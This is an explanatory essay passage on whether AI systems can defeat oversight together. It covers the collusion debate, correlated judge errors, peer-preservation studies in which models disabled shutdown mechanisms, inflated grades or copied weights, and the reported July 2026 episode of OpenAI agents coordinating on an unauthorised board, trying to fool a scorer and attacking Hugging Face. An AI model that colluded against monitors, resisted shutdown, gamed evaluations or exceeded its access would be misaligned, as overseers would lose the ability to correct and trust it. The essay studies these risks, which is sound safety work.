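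Some readers doubted that having more AI systems makes collusion harder. One pointed out that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both points can be right. Extra members help a coup, which needs only enough supporters, but they endanger a cover-up, which any member can expose. An AI plot is like a cover-up only while overseers can still act on a single report.

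Adam Jermyn, another participant in the discussion, doubted that developers could create several of the conditions. Many models will work over the internet, where it is hard to limit their communication, and language models share much of their knowledge because they learn from similar text. He worried most about copies of the same model, which he thought were reasonably likely to collude, and he knew of no way to prevent it.

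Drexler agreed that copies of an AI require caution, since they will give identical and possibly deceptive answers to identical questions. He said that for some purposes a developer should count any number of copies as one source of information. Developers could also deny copies a shared clock, making it harder for them to coordinate their timing, and could rerun a saved copy many times under different conditions to see whether its answers change. But he said he was arguing only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail would not refute him. Jermyn called that an unhelpful standard, because people deciding which approach to fund need to know how likely it is to work.

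Jermyn is right about the practical question, and developers have not built much of what Drexler describes. A contributor to the forum discussion *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* observed that all copies of ChatGPT were identical, and thought this supported earlier predictions that AI would behave like one large agent. Limits on communication have also failed. In July 2026, according to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a message board they had no permission to use.

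### How well do the six conditions hold up in experiments?

Experiments with pricing software provide mixed evidence on Drexler's conditions. Collusion gets harder as the number of programs grows. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the extra profit from collusion fell from 85% of the possible maximum with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four. This decline seems slower than among people. In early laboratory studies, groups of four or more people almost never colluded, though some later studies found that they could. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding more language models to a market broke up collusion.

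Only some kinds of diversity among AI systems help prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues ran open-weight language models as competing sellers. When the sellers were alike, prices rose 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when some sellers were more patient than others, and 7% when some had more data than others. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also broke up collusion. But pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not, because one set prices and the other followed, which made the high prices more stable.

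Using models from different companies may not help either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that mixing vendors does not in itself reduce collusion, and that a single participant can determine how high or how stable prices are. Yang found much the same for ordinary errors by AI judges. A developer who wants independent monitors should therefore focus more on each monitor's goals and information than on which company made it.

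Hiding AI systems' actions from one another does not always stop them from cooperating. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues placed Q-learning programs in a market where they could not be sure whether a rival had cheated. Given enough time, the programs still learned to collude. They started price wars whenever prices were low, even if the cause was weak demand rather than cheating.

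Programs that have learned to collude do so less with unfamiliar partners, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues gave such programs new partners, their extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20% of the maximum. It then rose quickly, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time. By analogy, moving AI monitors between teams might disrupt collusion if the developer did it often enough.

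These results are only loosely relevant to oversight. The pricing programs were seeking profit, as their designers intended, no supervisor was watching them, and none of them could earn a reward by informing on another. The experiments show that programs can reach stable cooperation without communicating, and that this is harder when there are more programs or some kinds of differences between them. They don't show what a capable AI would do if it were trying to deceive the people in charge of it.

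### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, answered Drexler in the same online discussion. He considered 20 AIs far more intelligent than people, all of which would do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. He thought it arrogant to assume that people could still arrange for them to betray one another. Without holding a meeting, each AI could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, given the range of minds they might have, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough. In the reporting model, AIs that all reasoned this way could push P close to 1, and adding more of them would then achieve very little.

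Yudkowsky's side argued that AIs with unrelated goals can have a common interest even if they are rivals, because the game between them is not constant-sum. This was a reply to the objection that an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips would have no reason to protect one that wants to fill it with stamps. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Suppose each AI cares only about whether it controls the future.

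| Outcome | Payoff to AI 1 | Payoff to AI 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 controls the future | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI 2 controls the future | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both AIs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total value to the two AIs is lower if people shut both down, so both have reason to avoid that outcome. They could agree to defeat people first and then toss a coin for control. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each AI, while being shut down is worth 0.

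The result changes if their goals are exact opposites, so that each AI scores 1 when it wins and −1 when the other does. The coin toss is then worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down, so neither AI gains by protecting the other. Yudkowsky accepted that one such AI might have a reason to betray the other, but he thought building an exactly opposed pair would require far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide.

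One critic in the discussion argued that ambitious AIs would still end up fighting each other, so any alliance between them would be temporary. But even a temporary alliance could last long enough for people to lose control. The critic also argued that an AI might just as well side with people against another AI. This second point is more promising, because people own the computers, supply the electricity and can immediately reward an AI for informing on another.

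Yudkowsky answered that people would make poor allies because they could not predict how such an AI would behave. He and Nate Soares develop this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, redesign themselves so that others could verify their intentions, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. People could not safely join such a deal because they could not tell an honest proposal from a trap.

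This kind of cooperation depends on AIs becoming very good at verifying one another's intentions. Researchers cannot yet read a large model's intentions reliably, even with full access to its parameters, and an AI under Drexler's restrictions would have much less information. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superhuman AI could do what researchers can't. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future abilities and doesn't follow from the AIs sharing an interest.

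### How Drexler answered

Drexler did not accept this as an argument against his proposal. He thought that dismissing promising safety methods for fear of collusion, as people were doing, required something like a theorem, not general claims about "smart entities". Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. He said that some possible set of 20 superintelligences surely contains one that would betray the rest, but that what matters is which AIs developers can produce with today's training methods before disaster strikes.

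Yudkowsky and Drexler agreed that relatively weak AIs might be kept from cooperating. Yudkowsky doubted that weak AIs could do anything powerful enough to protect the world from stronger ones that might arrive six months later. Drexler thought they could. He argued that systems Yudkowsky would call weak might still be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences in advance, so that stronger AIs would achieve little, whatever they planned.

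They also disagreed about what kind of AI would be safest. Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that worked on one narrow engineering problem and never thought about minds, with an alarm to end the project if it started to. AIs that watch one another have to think about deception constantly, so they would practise the skill their overseers fear. Drexler objected to picturing every capable system as a mind with its own plans. He noted that a language model learns to predict text and can imitate many characters without necessarily sharing their goals.

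Yudkowsky's picture fits agents that work for days towards a goal better than it fits the question-answering systems Drexler had in mind. Drexler's argument is strongest for a system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it. Developers give long-running agents memory, tools and other agents to work with because these make the agents useful, but doing so gives up several of his six conditions.

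### Why rewards for informers might fail

Overseers could try to break up a conspiracy by rewarding informers, which raises r. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work for long. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the situation to a city of sociopaths with a few children in charge. The children have a chest of treasure and reward anyone who exposes a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

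In the reporting model, the reward for reporting (r) cannot match the gain from a successful plot (v) if that gain would include everything the overseers could offer. With 14 other independent AIs and a gain of 1,000, the reward would have to be above 485 for reporting to be the better choice. According to the website, the temptation would be greatest at the worst moment. If people used untrusted AIs to help build a superintelligence that really did serve people, those AIs might realise that they were about to lose their last chance of taking control.

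Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a monitor has to be intelligent enough to understand every trick another AI might use, but that an AI that intelligent might betray people itself. They think adding AIs mostly makes the arrangement so complicated that nobody can see where it will fail.

The point about the prize is weaker than it looks if monitors are independent. Even if success were worth a million, 232 other monitors, each with a 5% chance of reporting, would be enough to make reporting the better choice. But this protection disappears if there is even a tiny chance that all the monitors decide as one, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect highly capable AIs to coordinate well. Their case therefore depends more on that coordination than on the size of the prize.

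### Karnofsky's checks and balances

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company that is within a year of building AI powerful enough to transform the world. He recommends that the company use a variety of AIs to check one another, and considers three ways this could fail.

When AIs disagree, people may be unable to tell which is right. If one AI accuses another of deception, either could be lying, and a false accusation might sound more convincing than a true one. The reporting model, however, assumes that staff will act on one report. Suppose they instead treat a single report as a false alarm and act only when at least two of the other AIs report. With the original numbers and the same reward, an AI would then do better by staying silent with up to 35 others, instead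 of 14.

The AIs might also engage in what Karnofsky calls "advanced collusion". Suppose one AI proposes a plan that would secretly lead to people losing control, and the company asks several others to criticise it. One critic spots the danger but says nothing, because it realises that if the plan succeeds, the AIs in charge afterwards could reward its silence, perhaps by recreating it after its shutdown. Less capable critics may notice neither the danger nor the possible reward. A critic that is well aligned or cares only about the near future might still warn the company, so the first AI would have to deceive it or make its warning hard to assess.

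For this to work, the critic has to believe that it will be rewarded. AIs might simply share a goal, as people who die for their country do. They might also make secret promises and inspect each other's internal workings to check that the promises are sincere. Karnofsky also mentions that an AI might cooperate because it suspects that other AIs are testing it in a simulation, though he leaves open how likely advanced AIs are to reason that way.

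An AI's willingness to cooperate against checks depends heavily on whether its goals are what Karnofsky calls indexical, meaning that they refer to the AI itself. An AI that wants to control many paperclips itself gains nothing if a successor gets them after it has been shut down. An AI that instead wants the world to contain many paperclips might accept shutdown to help that successor. In the reporting model, the first AI has a small v and the second has a small L. Karnofsky would expect much less deception from AIs with indexical goals, but he does not know which kind of goal training tends to produce.

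His remaining concern is that checks might work well for years and then fail once AIs became more capable. A single period of successful collusion could be enough for the AIs to corrupt their own training.

Karnofsky's main remedy is to make the monitors differ from one another. A company could punish some heavily for false alarms and others for missed problems. It could let only some of them examine another AI's internal activity, withhold random facts from some, or train the same model several times from different starting points. These measures would not have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of being caught can make deception much less worthwhile. The pricing experiments support some of his suggestions more than others, since differences in information disrupted collusion among Keppo and colleagues' sellers but differences in model size did not.

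Karnofsky also expects some benefit even from monitors that collude, since AIs rewarded for finding security holes would probably reveal some real ones while hiding the most important. His shorter essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, adds that competition could help if each AI is rewarded only for holes the others missed, because an AI that keeps a hole secret risks a rival reporting it first. He considers it a major open question whether collusion would defeat these checks. He has little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of an AI takeover in his scenario below 10% or above 90%.

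### Could large groups resist where pairs do not?

A middle position is that a carefully designed group of many different AIs could make collusion very unlikely, but two AIs with few restrictions, such as the two sides in a debate, would probably collude once they became superintelligent.

The reporting model partly supports this view. The table shows how likely each of the other AIs must be to report before reporting becomes an AI's better choice, with v = 10, L = 5 and r = 2. The right-hand column also includes a 30% chance that the others do whatever that AI does.

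| Size of group | Choices always independent | 30% chance that all decide as one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 76% |
| 5 | 17% | 30% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.4% |

For the risk of being reported to deter a pair of AIs from colluding, each has to think the other will probably report. In a group of 100, it is enough for each AI to think that any other has about a 1% chance of reporting. This is a weakness of debate as a safety method, which normally uses only two AIs, often copies of the same model. It also means that having a hundred monitors helps only if they are unlikely to all act the same way.

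Developers can sometimes avoid relying on the AIs' honesty. In some mathematical and computing tasks, an AI can suggest where to look for a solution while an ordinary program checks every result. Colluding AIs could then slow the search but could not get a false answer accepted. This works only where a program can check the answer, which excludes most questions about whether a plan is wise or another AI is trustworthy.

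### Which premises can researchers test?

Much of the dispute is about how independently AIs would decide, which researchers can measure now. They could stage rule-breaking in front of many monitors and count how often none of them reports it, first with copies of one model and then with models that differ in their goals and information. Yang's experiment did this for mistakes, where monitors miss a problem. A test of cooperation would also have to establish that the monitors had noticed the rule-breaking they didn't report.

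Researchers can also test how well AIs predict and trust one another. They could ask one model to forecast whether another will report, and check whether seeing the other's reasoning or parameters improves the forecast. They could then repeat the test with more capable models. Steadily better forecasts would support Yudkowsky's view that AIs could reach an understanding without talking. To investigate indexical goals, which refer to the model itself, researchers could let a model lower its own score to benefit a copy or a successor.

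Rewards are harder to study. An experiment can offer a model a higher score or more computing time, but it cannot credibly offer control of the world, which is the kind of prize the treasure chest argument concerns. A model that suspects it is being tested may also report everything during the test and behave differently later.

Whether weaker AIs can do enough to protect the world before stronger ones arrive depends partly on economics and politics. Drexler's design could work and still have little effect if companies find it cheaper to run a thousand copies of their best model with a shared workspace instead.

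No experiment on today's models can show directly what a superintelligence would do. If current monitors reliably reported one another, that would not settle the argument, because Yudkowsky already allows that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate. But if monitors covered for one another in a system that met all six of Drexler's conditions, that would be strong evidence against his claim that developers can readily avoid collusion.

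## Can AI systems defeat oversight together without agreeing to?

Deliberate collusion requires that at least one AI system has an aim its overseers would reject, that others expect to gain by helping, and that each trusts the rest to keep quiet. But AI systems can also defeat a check together when none of them intends to. They may make the same mistakes, pick up bad behaviour from one another, or each leave a problem for another to handle. Agents that are safe on their own may also push one another into unsafe choices. Any of these could cause correlated misbehaviour, in which many AI systems go wrong in the same way at the same time.

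### Monitors that share a blind spot

A monitor can't flag an error that it would have made itself. Suppose a coding agent and its monitor both learned from similar text that a certain encryption setting is secure, when it isn't. If the agent uses that setting, the monitor approves the code, and the insecure code goes into use even though both systems are honest.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

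κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, if two independent models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy instead agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions. For questions with more than two options, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

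Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to thousands of hard questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%.

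This can happen without favouritism, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it believes the same wrong answer, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, but caution that they showed only a correlation and tested similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The models in both papers are also old by now. Still, the trend is a problem for plans to rely more on AI monitors as models improve.

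More recent work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

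effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth only 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the "errors" are debatable because people often disagree about such items, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

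A different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, and these persisted in more capable versions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues in which three agents made joint errors about 3.5 times as often as independent agents would. Most of these tests used exam questions or text grading, so their figures do not carry over directly to a monitor watching an agent. But Yang's test with dangerous actions similarly found that two AI judges were little better than one.

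### Do models go easy on their own work?

A model may also judge an action more favorably because it took that action itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions for safety or correctness. Sometimes the action appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work, and sometimes the user presented the same action in a new conversation. Models tended to rate it as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files.

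Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, which was strongest when the model really had just produced the action. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere could therefore easily miss the bias. Khullar and colleagues note that researchers had worried about scheming copies of a model covering for each other, and that some of the same problems can arise in much weaker systems that aren't scheming. Showing the action to the monitor in a fresh conversation is an easy partial remedy for this form of the problem.

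It is less clear how much models favour their own writing when they don't see it as part of their own conversation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference persists when judges mark against a list of specific criteria, and that it is stronger when a judge recognises the work as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many measurements confuse bias with quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) mentions earlier work that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured their own model family. But in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor built on the model that wrote the text did no better than one from another family and showed no sign of favouring that text. Shared mistakes therefore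 seem a better-established problem for oversight than models favouring their own family.

### Behaviour that spreads from agent to agent

Models that behave well at first can later misbehave together because of something they read. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two ways this could happen. In the first, one agent influences another. An agent might leave a note arguing that it is fine to skip a slow security test, and a second agent might read the note, skip the test and repeat the argument to a third. In the July 2026 incident, at least one OpenAI agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

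How far a behaviour spreads among AI agents depends largely on how many others each affected agent affects in turn, as with an infectious disease. If the average is 0.8, one case grows to about five in total before the spread dies out. If the average is 1.2, the behaviour can keep spreading until there are no more agents to reach. A filter that blocked a third of the harmful messages would bring 1.2 down to 0.8, so a mediocre filter could sometimes be enough to stop the spread.

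The experimental evidence is mixed. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found this kind of spread easy to limit at present, but suggests this may partly reflect how hard it is to invent an idea for an experiment that would catch on among agents. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter because the text need not contain anything recognisably harmful. Nobody yet knows how strong the effect can become or whether it can reach the monitors.

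Agents can also pick up the same behaviour from a shared environment. Many agents at an AI company may work in one code repository, and a single file there could make every agent that reads it misbehave. The agents don't have to pass anything on, so blocking messages between them would not help. A monitor that reads everything an agent has read would also be exposed to the file. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. This might help if the file affects only some models, but the research on shared errors suggests that models from different families are less independent than one would hope.

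A developer might argue that a model is safe by showing that it has no hidden goal that it pursues across tasks. As Anderson points out, that would not rule out a large group of agents all going wrong because of something in their current task.

### When nobody takes responsibility

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others could help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

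The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times, with five Claude models. The table shows how much lower the teams' safety scores were. For the sepsis program, the score is the share of cases caught. For the second task, a news recommender, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

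| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer could not have predicted the second result from the first.

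Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Each coder had done its own part as instructed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference only for Opus 4.7.

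Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task, but only with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, and let that coder change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked for the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored 8 points lower. A similar remedy worked for teams writing consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects, though only Opus 4.1 had shown a clear gap there.

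For the experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier research had already found a gap, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about teams in general. They tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour. The classifier might share the agents' blind spots, but it had to support each judgement with an exact quotation, which reduces this concern. The success of the safety lead is stronger evidence than the 84% figure, because the result improved when the researchers changed who was responsible.

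The finding complicates the case for using many monitors, because the reporting model assumes that an AI is just as likely to speak up in a large group as in a small one. Suppose a lone agent checks for a problem 90% of the time, but each of nine agents checks only 10% of the time because it expects the others to check. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The team would miss far more than the lone agent, even though none of its members had a reason to hide anything.

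### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Better monitoring of each agent would not catch every problem of this sort, because a group can lack a safety property that all its members have. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, which means an agent accepts correction. In the paper's model, an agent is corrigible if it would rather wait for a person's approval than act at once or switch itself off.

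Their example is two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea internet cables. Each system can act, wait for approval or shut down. Each cell lists the payoff to AI 1, then the payoff to AI 2.

| | AI 2 acts | AI 2 waits | AI 2 shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| AI 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| AI 1 shuts down | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If AI 2 has shut down, AI 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. A developer who tested either system alone would conclude that it was corrigible. When both systems are running, each does best if they both wait. But if AI 1 expects AI 2 to act, it expects 3 from acting and 2 from waiting, so it acts too. With these payoffs, each system waits only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will.

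The general result does not require rivals like the two countries. Agrawal and colleagues also analyse agents that want exactly what the human overseer wants but are unsure what that is. The overseer sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough in its action would rather act without approval than risk a wrongful veto. In one version, an agent waits for approval if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Two agents that each expect 0.4 would therefore both wait if they were alone. But suppose acting together produces an extra benefit of 0.15. If either agent expects the other to act, its own action becomes worth 0.55 and it no longer waits, so both may act without approval.

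A group of corrigible agents of any size stays corrigible if the effects of their actions add up, with no bonus or penalty for acting together. Agrawal and colleagues show that even small departures from this condition can make the group stop being corrigible, and most real tasks that need several agents probably depart from it. Their proof of failure covers two agents that have fixed beliefs and choose at the same time. Letting agents communicate might reduce the problem or make it worse. The researchers show that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee a safe group, but they don't estimate how often real groups would fail.

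### Do models protect one another from shutdown?

Researchers have also tested whether a model will shield another model that has not asked for help. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) had eight models each grade another AI or manage its files at a fictional company, where doing the job properly would lead to that AI's shutdown or deletion. The researchers never told the model to protect the other AI, and only let it learn about the two AIs' past dealings.

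All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its parameters elsewhere, or behaved properly only when they expected to be monitored. Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other AI. Protection was weaker but still present when the other AI had been uncooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. An open refusal still interferes with oversight, but the overseers know about it.

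The presence of another AI also made some models more likely to protect themselves. In an experiment from Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% when it had information about a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. The four models tested behaved very differently, and some complied fully.

Critics doubt that these results show loyalty among AIs. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some suspect the models recognised an artificial test or responded to how the researchers had set it up. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said that models trained on human writing could be expected to act protectively, as people do. Yujin Potter replied that "peer-preservation" described an outcome and that the team had never claimed the models had a real motive to protect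 their peers. Another possible objection is that Google DeepMind researchers found models almost stopped scheming to save themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Fortune that her team's prompts had contained no such language.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, supports part of each side's case. It tested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with more protection for peers that had been cooperative. But some rates differed a lot, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model. So figures such as 99.7% are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

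The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in this test protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. This is strong evidence against a special solidarity among AIs, and suggests that models are lenient towards anyone who would suffer from an honest report. Leniency is still a problem for oversight, since inflated grades are inaccurate whether the motive is loyalty or something like kindness. But it should be easier to prevent than solidarity, because a developer could avoid telling the monitor whom it is grading, how well they have worked together or what will follow from a low score.

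### Why unplanned failures may do less harm

A monitor with a blind spot misses problems without choosing which ones. Suppose it overlooks 50 of every 1,000 problems because it shares the agent's mistaken beliefs. Most of those 50 will probably be minor. A colluding monitor could report 999 of the 1,000 and stay silent about the one that lets an AI escape control. It would do much better in ordinary tests, even though it would be far more dangerous.

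Unplanned failures are also easier to study and correct. Srinivasan and colleagues could see from the agents' records how responsibility had lapsed, and the agents did not resist when the researchers put one of them in charge of safety. Colluding AIs would have reason to hide the evidence and look for a way around the new arrangement.

Correlated failures already happen with current models, whereas dangerous deliberate collusion depends on abilities and aims that models may never have. Correlated failures could also be severe, because even rare shared errors can undo much of the benefit of extra layers of safeguards. Anderson considers them less risky than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate them, because a single cause could make every agent working in a company's code repository misbehave at the same moment.

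## What have groups of AI agents done in practice?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into some of its systems. OpenAI had launched the agents in a test of hacking ability and intended each one to work alone, but they found one another, divided up the work and carried on for days with no person directing them. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

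Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer one in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

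### Why the agents looked for help

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models also concluded that some tasks were impossible, which seems to have motivated them to cheat.

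Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger computing budgets were also more likely to join the discussion, because they kept trying for longer.

OpenAI had given the agents neither internet access nor a way to contact each other, but they shared an internal service for installing software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used this service to leave a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

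OpenAI had already missed several warnings. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but that staff on call decided the evaluation did not have to stop. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

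So containment had failed by June, but detection had not. The security tool worked, and the failure was in the human review that followed.

### A scorer that did not exist

Within hours of the new board's first message, agents had found a general way to work out the hidden code for any task. They could have submitted those codes and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, so they expected an automated scorer to read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. Much of what the agents did over the next few days was meant to fool it, and none of this improved their scores.

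The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed online, and on 11 July agents discovered security flaws that let them go further. Hundreds stopped their other work to help, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack.

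That percentage covers only agents that had already found the board, mostly while looking for a way to cheat, so it doesn't describe AI agents in general. It does show that these agents put up little resistance to the idea.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
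|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

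### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board's first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder. It had a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The second agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

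The agents developed rules as they needed them. They set up personal mailboxes, named owners for shared equipment, and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. They sent 429 signed messages.

These signatures showed only that two messages came from the same sender. That is much simpler than verifying that the sender is honest, which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest advanced AIs might learn to do with one another. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

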